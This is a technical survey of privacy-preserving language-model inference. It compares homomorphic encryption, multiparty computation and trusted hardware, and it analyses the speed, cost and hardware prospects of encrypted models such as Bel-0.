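Supporters of FHE object that trusted hardware shifts the user's trust from the cloud company to the chipmaker. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes such hardware as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The user has to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia to have designed the chip well and to guard the keys behind its signatures. By contrast, an intruder who read every wire in an FHE server would find the user's data only as ciphertexts.

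In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked current Intel and AMD servers by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The interposer captured only encrypted traffic, but these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produce the same ciphertext. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to recognise which values Intel's attestation software was reading while it signed. This revealed a signing key, which let them produce valid attestations for a machine that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

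In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed an attack in *DDRop* that changes what the processor reads. They built an interposer from $159 of parts that makes selected writes to memory disappear. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot tell that they are out of date. Asad and Grunseid describe the hardware as detecting such replays, but *DDRop* shows that it does not.

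On Intel servers, the researchers used old data to access any address in memory. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its contents in readable form and then restored the original data to hide the intrusion. In another test, they started their own machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. A key server following step 3 would have sent that machine the key to the weights. A stricter memory setting would stop the debug attack but not the forged measurement. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief access to the machine to install the board (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

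The manufacturers do not claim to prevent physical attacks. AMD says that such attacks are out of scope and that it plans no fix for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also considers them out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and, according to Chuang and colleagues, said that no software update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. The Battering RAM researchers, who had earlier attacked older memory, therefore expected a better device to work on current servers, SecurityWeek reported in 2025, and DDRop confirmed this within a year.

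### Attacks through software

Other attacks need only control of the host's software, which trusted hardware is supposed to withstand. Several published in 2026 target AMD's protected virtual machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked misdirects memory traffic on the chip's internal network while the server starts, which lets a malicious host read and change protected memory every time. *Mior* (2026) exploits the same network. AMD's security processor keeps a table of who owns each part of memory, and Mior diverts the processor's writes to a device that the attacker controls. The processor then finishes its checks even though the real table has not been set up. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in the processor's cache, its small fast memory. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, tampers with a running program instead of reading its data.

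AMD treats flaws like these as its responsibility. The Hacker News reports that the company listed firmware and microcode fixes for Mior and SKYFALL in August 2026, with further updates for server makers planned for November and December. Users then depend on the cloud company to install the fixes and on attestation to show that it has done so.

Some leaks come from the program's behaviour. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host could infer secrets by watching which parts of memory a protected machine uses. For example, a program that looks up each word of a prompt in a table touches a different place for each word. Intel says developers can prevent this with careful programming, and AMD's *TDXRay* likewise puts the problem outside AMD's threat model. FHE programs avoid this leak automatically because their steps never depend on the data.

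Attestation also has a weakness that an attacker can exploit without breaking into the genuine chip. It shows that a real chip is running the right program, but the user's device may be connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation while sending her data to a compromised one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing.

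### Who has the machine

The danger from the physical attacks depends on who can reach the server. Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers designed these chips for data centres whose operators keep intruders out, but many customers use them to avoid having to trust the operator. A frontier laboratory that rents guarded buildings from a large cloud company must mainly worry about insiders, tampering during delivery and governments that can demand access. When a model's owner installs it on a customer's premises, the most likely attacker is the customer, who has physical access to the chip.

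Operators can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from particular processors in known locations. Apple keeps a public-style ledger of its machines, which it can add to but can't remove machines from without being noticed. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestations based on chips from at least two independent companies, so someone who forged Intel's attestation would still have to forge one from at least one other company. Attestation coverage can be incomplete, though. Yin and Wang found that customers could not verify the software that controls the connections between GPUs on servers with several B300s.

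Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends trusted hardware for protecting model weights at its two highest security levels, provided the hardware resists physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude those attacks from the protection they promise, so a laboratory would have to add guards, locked racks and inspections. If it ran the model under FHE with both the weights and the prompts encrypted, it could concentrate the guards on the machines that hold the key. Most published FHE systems leave the weights readable, however, so with those it would have to guard every server.

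MPC is a third option, which requires no faith in a chip maker and which Ganji describes as less costly than FHE.

| | Whom or what one must trust | What can leak | Model run in tests | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | The mathematics, the key holder, and the server to run the right program | Size and timing of requests; the weights, if they are not encrypted and an intruder reaches the server | Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion weights | 100 to 100,000 times |
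| MPC | Enough of the parties not to collude | Size and timing of requests; everything if too many parties collude | Mamba-2 document classifier, combined with FHE | 77 minutes for a 2,048-token document |
| Trusted hardware | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine | Patterns of memory use; prompts and weights if an attack succeeds | Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights | 1 to 40 per cent across the GPU tests above |

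## How slow encrypted language models are now

Bel-0, Belfort's public chatbot, writes about two tokens a second. Earlier in 2026, researchers estimated 97 seconds per token for a model of the same size. Encryption still makes Bel-0's latency (how long one user waits) about 70 times as high, and it reduces each GPU's throughput (how much it produces per second for all users together) by a factor of tens of thousands.

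### From BERT to Llama

The systems of 2025 ran much smaller models. THOR ran BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 with about 110 million weights, which classifies text but does not write it. One pass over 128 tokens took about ten minutes on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020. MOAI took 141 seconds for the same pass on a newer H200. *EncryptedLLM* timed a single pass through GPT-2, an early text generator, and reported that using a GPU made it more than 200 times faster.

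Llama-3-8B has more than seventy times as many weights as BERT-base. Yu and colleagues estimate that their system, Cachemir, needs about 97 seconds to generate one token with this model on one A100, at 128-bit security with a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens.

This figure was estimated from separate timings of the parts of a layer, rather than measured by generating a whole answer. The parts add up to 3.02 seconds, and a token has to pass through 32 layers. This method can miss work that happens between the parts. The encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and the A100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a real run would have to keep loading the weights or encoding them again. An A100 can load roughly 25 gigabytes a second from the main computer, so loading 500 gigabytes would take 20 seconds per token. If the timings leave this out, the true figure is about a fifth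 higher.

The 97 seconds include part of the time needed to read the prompt. In the breakdown for ordinary processors, this part is exactly an eighth of the rest of the step, and the prompt makes up an eighth of the 512 tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore seem to assume that a prompt token takes as long as a generated one. Without the prompt-reading time, each token takes about 85 seconds on the GPU. At that speed, a user would wait an hour and a half for the first word and about twelve hours for the full answer of 448 tokens.

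Replacing softmax and the other curved functions with polynomials did little harm to the model's predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text (lower is better), stayed at 8.83 on the WikiText-2 collection. That score almost certainly comes from running the modified model without encryption, because an encrypted run through the roughly 245,000 words in the collection's test portion would take nine months at 97 seconds per word. The score therefore leaves out the errors that CKKS adds.

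Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, ran all 32 layers in sequence. It took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, the generation after the A100, and its memory use peaked at 58.9 gibibytes. That time includes only the server's work on the layers, not the encryption on the user's device. Themis stops after processing the prompt, so the time is roughly the wait for a first token, and there is no matching figure for the rest of the answer.

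Fan and colleagues do not state a security level for Themis, but it is probably below 128 bits. Its chain of moduli adds up to about 2,200 bits, before the extra bits that key switching needs. Yu and colleagues use 1,763 bits with polynomials of the same length. For a fixed polynomial length, security is roughly inversely proportional to the number of bits in the modulus, which would put Themis at about 100 bits of security at best. Reaching 128 bits would require either a smaller modulus, and so more frequent bootstrapping, or longer polynomials, which make every operation slower.

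The evidence on accuracy is also thin. On eight short samples, with 1,016 tokens to predict, the polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79. That test also ran without encryption, and the paper has only the placeholder "XXX" for the encrypted model's result. Fan and colleagues do report that three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

### Bel-0

Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the same model, on eight B200s, which are two generations newer than the A100. De Poorter says it starts answering within five seconds and then writes about two tokens a second. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, gives 4.8 seconds and 1.7 tokens a second. Faisal also says Bel-0 uses CKKS with 128-bit security and keeps the model's original weights. The best academic prototype, Sylph, produces one token every twelve seconds.

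Bel-0 runs at 1.7 tokens a second, or 0.59 seconds per token. That is about 145 times as fast as Cachemir, which is estimated to take 85 seconds per token. Much of the speedup comes from hardware. Bel-0 has eight cards instead of one, and each can read its memory about four times as fast as Cachemir's card. If the work divided perfectly among the eight cards, the hardware would explain a factor of 32. The remaining factor of four or five presumably comes from better software and better ways of arranging the computation.

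Bel-0 also chooses each token under encryption. Only two months earlier, Kun had written that every encrypted language model he knew of sent its output back to the user's device after each token. Bel-0's network traffic supports the claim that it works differently. Belfort's *Current limitations* reports about 0.5 megabytes for a request and 1.4 megabytes when the server also streams a 100-token answer, so the answer itself takes about 9 kilobytes per token. A full list of scores for one token would take about 3.6 megabytes with the ciphertexts that Yu and colleagues use. Choosing tokens under encryption would also stop users from reconstructing the final layer of a provider's secret model from the scores.

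Faisal reports that Bel-0 picked a different token from the unencrypted model in 0.028 per cent of cases, or about 85 of the 304,061 tokens in a test with 1,000 prompts. At Bel-0's speed, a test of this size would take about two days, so it could have run under full encryption. A 300-token answer would have about an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one different token. One changed token can alter everything after it, although the new wording need not be worse.

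The preview limits prompts to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513. A longer context would need a larger encrypted cache, which has to stay in the GPUs' memory. Belfort would also have to spread the prompt over several ciphertexts and retune the precision of the calculations. For the same reason, Bel-0 does not carry earlier exchanges over to the next question. It also serves only one request at a time.

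The preview also lacks its main privacy guarantee. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so Belfort and anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it. De Poorter's announcement nevertheless says that only the user holds the key that opens the answer. The chat page invites people to "Ask anything. Even what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests questions about lab results and named clients, but below that Belfort warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

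Belfort chose the shared key for convenience, and says testers have already used Bel-0 with keys of their own. Each user's evaluation keys would be about 45 gigabytes. Faisal says a user's keys take about an hour to generate. Uploading them over a 100-megabit connection would take another hour, though a user would have to do this only once.

Even with individual keys, users would have no proof that the server ran the right model. Belfort replies that conventional cloud services don't provide such proof either, although those that use trusted hardware offer attestation.

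### Why the published figures are hard to compare

The three systems that run a Llama model with eight billion weights compare as follows:

| | Cachemir | Themis | Bel-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | One A100 | One H100 | Eight B200s |
| Security | 128 bits | Not stated, probably about 100 bits or less | 128 bits |
| Prompt | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | Up to 128 tokens |
| Wait for first token | About 90 minutes | About 6 minutes | 4.8 seconds |
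| Each further token | 85 seconds | Not measured | 0.6 seconds |
| Memory | Hundreds of gigabytes for encoded weights; 17 for a cache of 1,024 tokens | 59 gibibytes at peak | 45 gigabytes for evaluation keys, plus weights and cache |
| Effect on accuracy | Perplexity unchanged, tested without encryption | Perplexity up by 0.12, tested without encryption | 0.028 per cent of tokens differ |
| Basis of the timing | Sum of timed parts | Complete run of 32 layers | Working public service |

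Even rows that look alike are not directly comparable. Cachemir's wait for a first token follows from an assumption about how it reads the prompt, and a system that read all 64 tokens together would probably have a much shorter wait. Themis packs its prompt tokens together and averages 2.9 seconds per token.

Comparisons with older systems depend heavily on the task. Yu and colleagues say that Cachemir is 67 times as fast as THOR, and Fan and colleagues say that Themis is 4.5 times as fast as THOR. These figures don't show that Cachemir is faster than Themis, because the two teams measured THOR differently. Yu and colleagues estimated, without running it, how long THOR would take to generate one token at a total length of 512. Without a cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each token. They counted the operations needed and multiplied them by the average time for each on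 an ordinary processor, which gave twelve days for one token. Fan and colleagues timed their adapted THOR on a 128-token prompt, which took 1,652 seconds on the same H100 as Themis.

Differences in what the researchers encrypted also affect comparisons. Fan and colleagues' list of earlier systems includes one by Park and colleagues that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds, but encrypted only the last 128 tokens and treated the rest as public. It ran on eight consumer GPUs, for a total of 680 GPU-seconds, while Themis took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on a single, more powerful GPU. Fan and colleagues warn against calculating speed-ups from their list.

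### What one answer costs

Bel-0 cannot yet write a 1,000-token answer (about 750 words), but the GPU time for one can be estimated from its speed. At two tokens a second, the answer would take 500 seconds on eight GPUs, or 1.1 GPU-hours. At 1.7 tokens a second, it would take 588 seconds, or 1.3 GPU-hours. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because each new token has to attend to a longer cache.

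Faisal says Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption, which implies that the unencrypted model produces about 120 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, the 1,000-token answer would take a little over eight seconds. This comparison leaves out how much hardware each system uses and how many people it serves at once.

Prices give a better idea of the difference in throughput. Faisal reports that a dollar buys 5.6 million tokens from the same model without encryption. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, a dollar pays for Bel-0's eight GPUs for 112 seconds, enough for about 190 tokens. The 1,000-token answer costs about $5.20 with encryption and about a fiftieth of a cent without it. At the same rent, the unencrypted price corresponds to about 6,200 tokens a second from each GPU.

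| | Without encryption | Bel-0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | 120 tokens per second | 1.7 tokens per second | 70 |
| Output per GPU, all users | 6,200 tokens per second | 0.21 tokens per second | 29,000 |

The second ratio is rough. It would be about 22,000 at a rent of $3 an hour and 37,000 at $5, and the unencrypted price may include a profit or a discount. But no plausible rent would bring the ratio close to 70.

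The two ratios differ so much because ordinary servers share work between users. To produce one token, a GPU reads all 16 gigabytes of Llama's weights from its memory. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so this takes 2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 7 microseconds at the chip's full speed, so a GPU with a single user spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Once it has read a weight, it can use it for hundreds of other users' tokens with hardly any delay. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) charts a B200 server's performance with 1 to 1,024 AI agents using it at once. For that test, the company tuned the software for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model, and tripled the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program. The unencrypted systems FHE competes with are therefore getting faster too.

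An encrypted server can share much less between users. It can use the same encoded weights for everyone, but it has to bootstrap each user's ciphertexts separately, with that user's evaluation keys. It cannot pack numbers from people with different keys into one ciphertext. Four sets of evaluation keys would fill a B200's memory, which is about 180 gigabytes. Employees of one company could avoid part of this problem by sharing a key, if they were willing to let one another's devices decrypt their prompts.

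Some sharing is still possible, and Belfort estimates from its own benchmarks that several users on one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. At $4 an hour, that is about 3 tokens a second from one GPU, fifteen times what Bel-0 achieves per GPU today. The estimate suggests that one request leaves much of the eight cards idle, perhaps because they spend time waiting for one another. Faisal presents the 2,800 tokens as the present cost, but on its own page Belfort describes them as an estimate for a service with several users. Faisal also says that encryption makes the model more than 600 times as expensive, but 5.6 million divided by 2,800 is 2,000, so the model would be about 2,000 times as expensive even if Belfort reached its estimate.

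For many tasks, a long wait matters less than a high price. Belfort recommends Bel-0, at its present speed, for jobs such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight. In a ten-hour night, Bel-0 could write about 61,000 tokens if reading the documents took no time. With 4.8 seconds for each prompt, it could write about 560 summaries of 100 tokens each. At $4 per GPU-hour, the night would cost $320, or about 57 cents for a summary of a document no longer than 128 tokens. A hospital might pay that for a few important records but probably not for its whole archive.

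### Where the time goes

The breakdowns for Cachemir and Themis show how the work changes between writing one new token and reading a whole prompt. These are the times in seconds for a single layer:

| Part of the layer | Cachemir, one new token | Themis, 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 1.78 | 2.30 |
| Weight matrices and SiLU | 0.70 | 5.65 |
| Attention, including softmax | 0.15 | 1.40 |
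| Normalisation | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Rearranging numbers between steps | – | 1.27 |
| Share of reading the prompt | 0.38 | – |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 3.02 | 11.12 |

(Cachemir's parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.)

Bootstrapping takes 59 per cent of the time spent generating a new token and 21 per cent of the time spent processing a prompt. The main reason for the difference is that bootstrapping a ciphertext takes the same time however many useful numbers it holds. A new token fills an eighth of a ciphertext, while a 128-token prompt fills sixteen ciphertexts completely. A chatbot spends most of its time generating tokens one at a time, which is the less efficient task.

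Yu and colleagues say that choosing better places to bootstrap reduced running time by a factor of 1.98, but their breakdown shows a much smaller gain. On an ordinary processor, the time per layer falls only from 523 to 478 seconds, and bootstrapping takes 360 seconds of that with either placement. The factor of 1.98 matches the ratio of 463 to 234 milliseconds, which seem to be the times that the old and new methods take to search for good places.

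The smaller saving comes from running other operations at lower levels, where the modulus is shorter. On an ordinary processor, Cachemir takes 4.31 seconds to run one of Llama's 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplications at level 13 and 0.61 seconds at level 1. A system that always refreshes ciphertexts to the highest level therefore slows down the operations that follow.

Computing the nonlinear functions (softmax, SiLU and the two normalisations) takes less than 2 per cent of Cachemir's time on a GPU. These functions slow inference mainly by making bootstrapping necessary. Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues (2026), in *ELLMo*, likewise attribute the slowness to the deep polynomials these functions need, along with the rotations that packing requires.

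Fan and colleagues reduced this part of the running time by accepting larger errors. They first limited each polynomial's error to 0.00024, then added random errors to an unencrypted model to see how much it could tolerate. It tolerated errors of up to 0.02 in SiLU, about 80 times the original limit, as long as they also set the limits for the other functions carefully. The relaxed polynomials gave the same perplexity as the strict ones, 12.79. SiLU's running time fell from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds per layer, and that of the whole feed-forward network, which contains SiLU, fell from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds. This saving is useful but small, since the full layer takes eleven seconds.

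The time spent on key switching depends on how the system arranges its numbers. Each rotation needs a key switch, and in the adapted version of THOR, rotations took 3.9 of the 4.9 seconds needed to multiply queries by keys. In a direct comparison, Themis's arrangement cut that step from 9.88 to 0.34 seconds. Themis saved even more on the weight matrices, for which THOR's arrangement required 425,984 separately encoded pieces per layer. Reusing the pieces cut encoding time from 30 seconds per layer to about one.

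Memory traffic contributes to all these running times. At its full modulus, a ciphertext in Themis takes up about 36 megabytes. To switch keys, the server cuts the ciphertext into five pieces and multiplies each by its own part of an evaluation key, so the key takes up at least 180 megabytes. The fast cache on an H100 holds only 50 megabytes, so the GPU has to fetch the key from its main memory, which takes about 60 microseconds at 3 terabytes a second. Software can reduce this traffic by batching rotations by the same amount. The cache of attention keys and values is also large. For 1,024 tokens, it takes up about 17 gigabytes in Yu and colleagues' system, compared with about 0.13 gigabytes on an ordinary server.

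### Training under encryption

All these measurements are for running trained models, and training one is much harder. Njungle and colleagues needed almost nine seconds per image just to run a small image network, and Llama-3-8B has about 30,000 times as many weights.

By a rough calculation, training Llama-3-8B under encryption would take more than 4 million GPU-years, or more than 40 years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens in about 1.3 million H100-hours, which is nearly 30,000 times less GPU time. At Themis's 2.9 seconds per token, one H100 would need about 1.4 million years to run the model once over that text. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, which roughly triples the total.

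Even this estimate is too low, because it assumes that the server can read the weights. If the training data are secret, every adjustment calculated from them is encrypted, so the weights become ciphertexts after the first step. The server then has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts in every layer. Each adjustment also uses up levels, so the server has to bootstrap all 244,000 ciphertexts that hold the weights.

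## Whether the speed gap can be closed

Encrypted language models have sped up quickly, as optimists point out. Michiel Van Beirendonck, Belfort's chief technology officer, says in De Poorter's announcement that these models used to take minutes per token and that Bel-0 takes about half a second. But a factor of up to 32 in Bel-0's 145-fold speedup over Cachemir came from using more and newer GPUs. Belfort cannot use eight times as many GPUs every year, and newer GPUs also speed up ordinary AI.

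Sceptics say that much of the extra work is inherent in the encryption scheme. Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026, before Bel-0 came out, that existing systems were far from practical deployment. Some of the work is hard to remove. In CKKS, 32,768 weights fill a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients, and the server multiplies it by both polynomials of a ciphertext, so each weight takes four multiplications instead of one. Even at level 1 the modulus has 94 bits, which a computer with 32-bit arithmetic splits into three pieces, so four multiplications become twelve. Ordinary AI also runs on GPU circuits specialised for short numbers, which are many times faster than those for 32-bit arithmetic. With current packing, encrypted matrix multiplication will probably stay at least tens of times slower than unencrypted multiplication, even without rotations or bootstrapping.

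An unencrypted model now produces about 29,000 times as much output per GPU as Bel-0. Engineers can try to narrow this gap by using better algorithms, building special chips or changing the models themselves.

### Better algorithms

Bootstrapping takes more than half of Cachemir's time for each new token, so it gets the most attention. TFHE's programmable bootstrapping, also called functional bootstrapping, applies a function while it refreshes a ciphertext, which saves the levels that a separate polynomial would use. In *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026) do the same in CKKS by adding a second trigonometric series to the sine-like curve of ordinary bootstrapping. They choose the series so that refreshing the numbers also applies the desired function.

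On a workstation GPU, their software refreshes 16,384 numbers in 4.82 milliseconds. Refreshing them and applying GELU takes 5.55 milliseconds. The best earlier software took 40.4 milliseconds on the same GPU for a quarter as many numbers. However, the refreshed ciphertext has only one level left, so the server must refresh it again after a single multiplication. The result is also accurate to only about 7.4 bits, or one part in 170. For numbers as large as 10, that would be an error of about 0.06, three times what Fan and colleagues' model tolerated in SiLU.

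Another approach is to bootstrap less often. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses the fact that an encrypted program always follows the same plan, so the programmer can work out every ciphertext's level in advance. Before each stage, the system refreshes a ciphertext only if it has too few levels for that stage. The system also packs attention scores together. After the server multiplies queries by keys, thousands of slots hold only a few dozen different numbers, so the server can move the numbers from several ciphertexts into one, refresh that one and spread them out again. Together with a cache, these methods cut the number of bootstraps per token for GPT-2 small from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time on one H100 from 4,715 to 544 seconds.

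The server chooses each token under encryption. Leaving this choice to the user's device would save only 2.2 per cent of the server's time.

GPT-2 small has about a sixty-fifth as many weights as Llama-3-8B, so 544 seconds per token is still very slow compared with Bel-0. One reason is that each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds. Cerium, a rival system that Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite, bootstraps in 14.5 milliseconds on one B200 and leaves more levels. A B200 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so better software probably accounts for roughly a factor of ten of the speedup.

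These savings multiply. For Llama-3-8B with a context of 32 tokens, Kanpak and Unat calculate that their optimisations cut the bootstrapping time for one token from 9.5 hours to 26 minutes. Cerium's speed would reduce that to about one minute.

### Why FHE strains ordinary chips

Multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients term by term would take 4.3 billion multiplications. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) avoids most of them by converting each polynomial into a list of its values at fixed points, which can then be multiplied pair by pair. For example, at x = 0, 1 and 2, the polynomial 1 + 2x has the values 1, 3 and 5, and 3 + x has the values 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying each pair gives 3, 12 and 25, which are the values of the product, 3 + 7x + 2x², at the same points. The NTT takes about half a million multiplications to convert a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients.

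The server has to convert back and forth constantly, because key switching includes steps that work only on coefficients. It also needs a separate NTT for every 32-bit piece of the modulus, and a 1,747-bit modulus has 55 pieces. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of the computation in key switching to NTTs. Speeding up NTTs alone does not help enough, though. *Hermes* (2026) presents a dedicated NTT design with up to 13.6 times the throughput of a GPU. If NTTs took half the running time, that design would still make the whole program less than twice as fast.

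The other limit is moving data. In the designs that Kim and colleagues studied, a ciphertext at the highest level takes up 24 mebibytes and an evaluation key takes up to 60. Many operations do very little arithmetic on each number they load, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle much of the time. The problem is worst in the part of bootstrapping that moves the message from coefficients into slots. This step multiplies the ciphertext by a large matrix and needs several rotated copies of the ciphertext at once. Together with a key, these copies can take up 180 mebibytes.

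Designers of FHE chips therefore devote about half the chip area to memory. When Kim and colleagues cut one design's memory from 200 to 104 mebibytes, some programs took almost twice as long. Their solution splits the matrix into many simpler ones, so that fewer copies are in use at a time, and compresses the matrices 32-fold by exploiting repeated values. Together with some small hardware changes, this made programs 1.84 times as fast on average with less memory.

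### What the chips have achieved

Much of the work on real chips goes back to DPRIVE, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA that aimed to make encrypted computation take only about ten times as long as ordinary computation. Galois, Duality, SRI and Intel led its four teams. *BASALISC* (Geelen, Van Beirendonck et al., 2023) describes the Galois team's design for a 150-square-millimetre chip 10,000 times as fast as reference software. Van Beirendonck later co-founded Belfort.

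Intel demonstrated a working chip called Heracles in early 2026. All About Industries' *Intel shows functional FHE accelerator for calculations on encrypted data* reports that it ran seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel server processor, while using 176 watts. In the demonstration, it checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds instead of 15 milliseconds. At that rate, 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes instead of 17 days, according to daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*. Intel has announced no plans to sell the chip, and ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls it a proof of concept with few tasks to run so far.

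A specialized chip has a larger speedup over an ordinary processor than over the GPUs that encrypted AI already uses. Cachemir ran a layer about 160 times as fast on an A100 GPU as on an ordinary processor, so Heracles may be roughly 7 to 35 times as fast as an A100, and its lead over a B200 would be smaller. This estimate is rough because the processors and tasks were different. Heracles's lower power use may prove as valuable as its speed, since a B200 can draw about 1,000 watts.

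Niobium, an American start-up whose engineers worked on BASALISC, is preparing a chip for production at Samsung. daily.dev puts the manufacturing deal at $6.9 million. *fhe-llm-demo*, an independent developer's test program for Niobium's cloud service, encrypts both the question and the weights, but its model has a vocabulary of only 65 tokens and has memorised only 20 answers.

The fastest published figures come from simulations of chips that nobody has built:

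| System | Hardware | Time for one bootstrap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | One H100 | 368 ms | Measured |
| Cerium | One B200 | 14.5 ms | Measured |
| Cerium | Eight B200s | 7.5 ms | Measured |
| Agulló-Domingo and colleagues | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4.8 ms (low precision, one level left) | Measured |
| FAST | Special chip | 1.4 ms | Simulated |
| WHET | Special chip | 0.9 ms | Simulated |

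If WHET performed as simulated, one chip would bootstrap about 16 times as fast as a B200 and 8 times as fast as eight of them. Eight B200s run a single bootstrap only about twice as fast as one, because the cards have to keep exchanging data. Kanpak and Unat ran separate bootstraps on different GPUs, but four cards cut the time for a small model by only 11 to 13 per cent. Extra GPUs are more useful for serving more users.

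### Models designed for encryption

Llama's designers chose operations that GPUs handle easily on unencrypted data. Someone designing a model for FHE would avoid long chains of multiplications, functions that polynomials approximate badly, and caches that keep growing.

State-space models, such as the Mamba-2 model in the FESC system, replace attention with a running summary of the text. For each token, the model multiplies the summary by one number and adds another. Processing 2,048 tokens in order would take 2,048 successive multiplications, far more than any level budget allows. But the server can combine steps before it computes the summary. If one token turns the summary h into 2h + 1 and the next multiplies the result by 3 and adds 4, together they turn h into 3(2h + 1) + 4 = 6h + 7. The server combines tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so it needs only eleven rounds to combine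 all 2,048, and some more to recover the summaries in between.

Zhu and colleagues report that their system's running time fell from 77 minutes on one A100 to 36 minutes on four. These times are for sorting documents with a 12-layer model and include MPC for the nonlinear steps, so they are weak evidence of how fast a chatbot would run under FHE alone. The design is still attractive for writing long texts because the summary stays the same size, whereas a transformer's encrypted cache grows with every token.

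Developers can also train a model with polynomials in place of functions such as SiLU, so that the server doesn't have to approximate those functions. Squaring a number, for example, takes only one multiplication. The gain is limited because multiplying by the weight matrices also uses up levels. If such a change removed half of Cachemir's bootstraps, each token would take about 30 per cent less time. Squaring also makes large numbers much larger, which can make training unstable.

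Belfort plans to follow Bel-0 with Bel-1 in 2027. De Poorter describes Bel-1 as built specifically for encryption. Belfort is aiming for models with 27 and 70 billion weights in Bel-1 and its successor, Bel-2. Training a new model of either size would be expensive for a start-up. Llama-3-8B took 1.3 million GPU-hours, so a model with 27 billion weights would take about 4.4 million on the same amount of text. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $9 million. Belfort raised $6 million in 2025, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). Adapting an existing open model would be much cheaper but would leave Belfort less freedom to change the design.

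### A larger model and a longer task

An AI agent that writes and tests software might produce 100,000 tokens for one task. Bel-0 runs at 1.7 tokens a second, so the task would take 16 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $520 at $4 per GPU-hour. Running the same model without encryption would cost about two cents for the task.

The table extends this to larger models, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of weights, that the eight GPUs serve one user, and that a speed-up reduces waiting time and cost equally. It leaves out the time the agent spends reading and the growth in attention computation as the text gets longer.

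| Weights | At Bel-0's efficiency | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 hours, $520 | 1.6 hours, $52 | 10 minutes, $5 |
| 70 billion | 6 days, $4,600 | 14 hours, $460 | 1.4 hours, $46 |
| 1 trillion | 85 days, $65,000 | 8.5 days, $6,500 | 20 hours, $650 |

A tenfold speed-up would let Bel-0 write faster than most people read, which is enough for conversation with a small model. An agent with 70 billion weights could finish a task overnight, but only valuable work would justify the cost. With a hundredfold speed-up, a 70-billion-weight model could hold a conversation, and a trillion-weight agent could finish a task within a day.

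The assumption about size is probably too pessimistic for Llama-3-70B. One token's numbers fill an eighth of a ciphertext in Llama-3-8B and a quarter in Llama-3-70B, so a bootstrap takes the same time for both. Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many weights, but it needs only about 2.5 times as much bootstrapping because it has 80 layers instead of 32. Based on Cachemir's breakdown, a whole token might take only four or five times as long as it does with Llama-3-8B.

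Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which reduce computation by using only a small share of their weights for each token. Encryption prevents this because it hides which experts are selected, so the server has to run all of them. For a model with a trillion weights, an encrypted server would use every weight for each token, while an ordinary server might use a twentieth of them.

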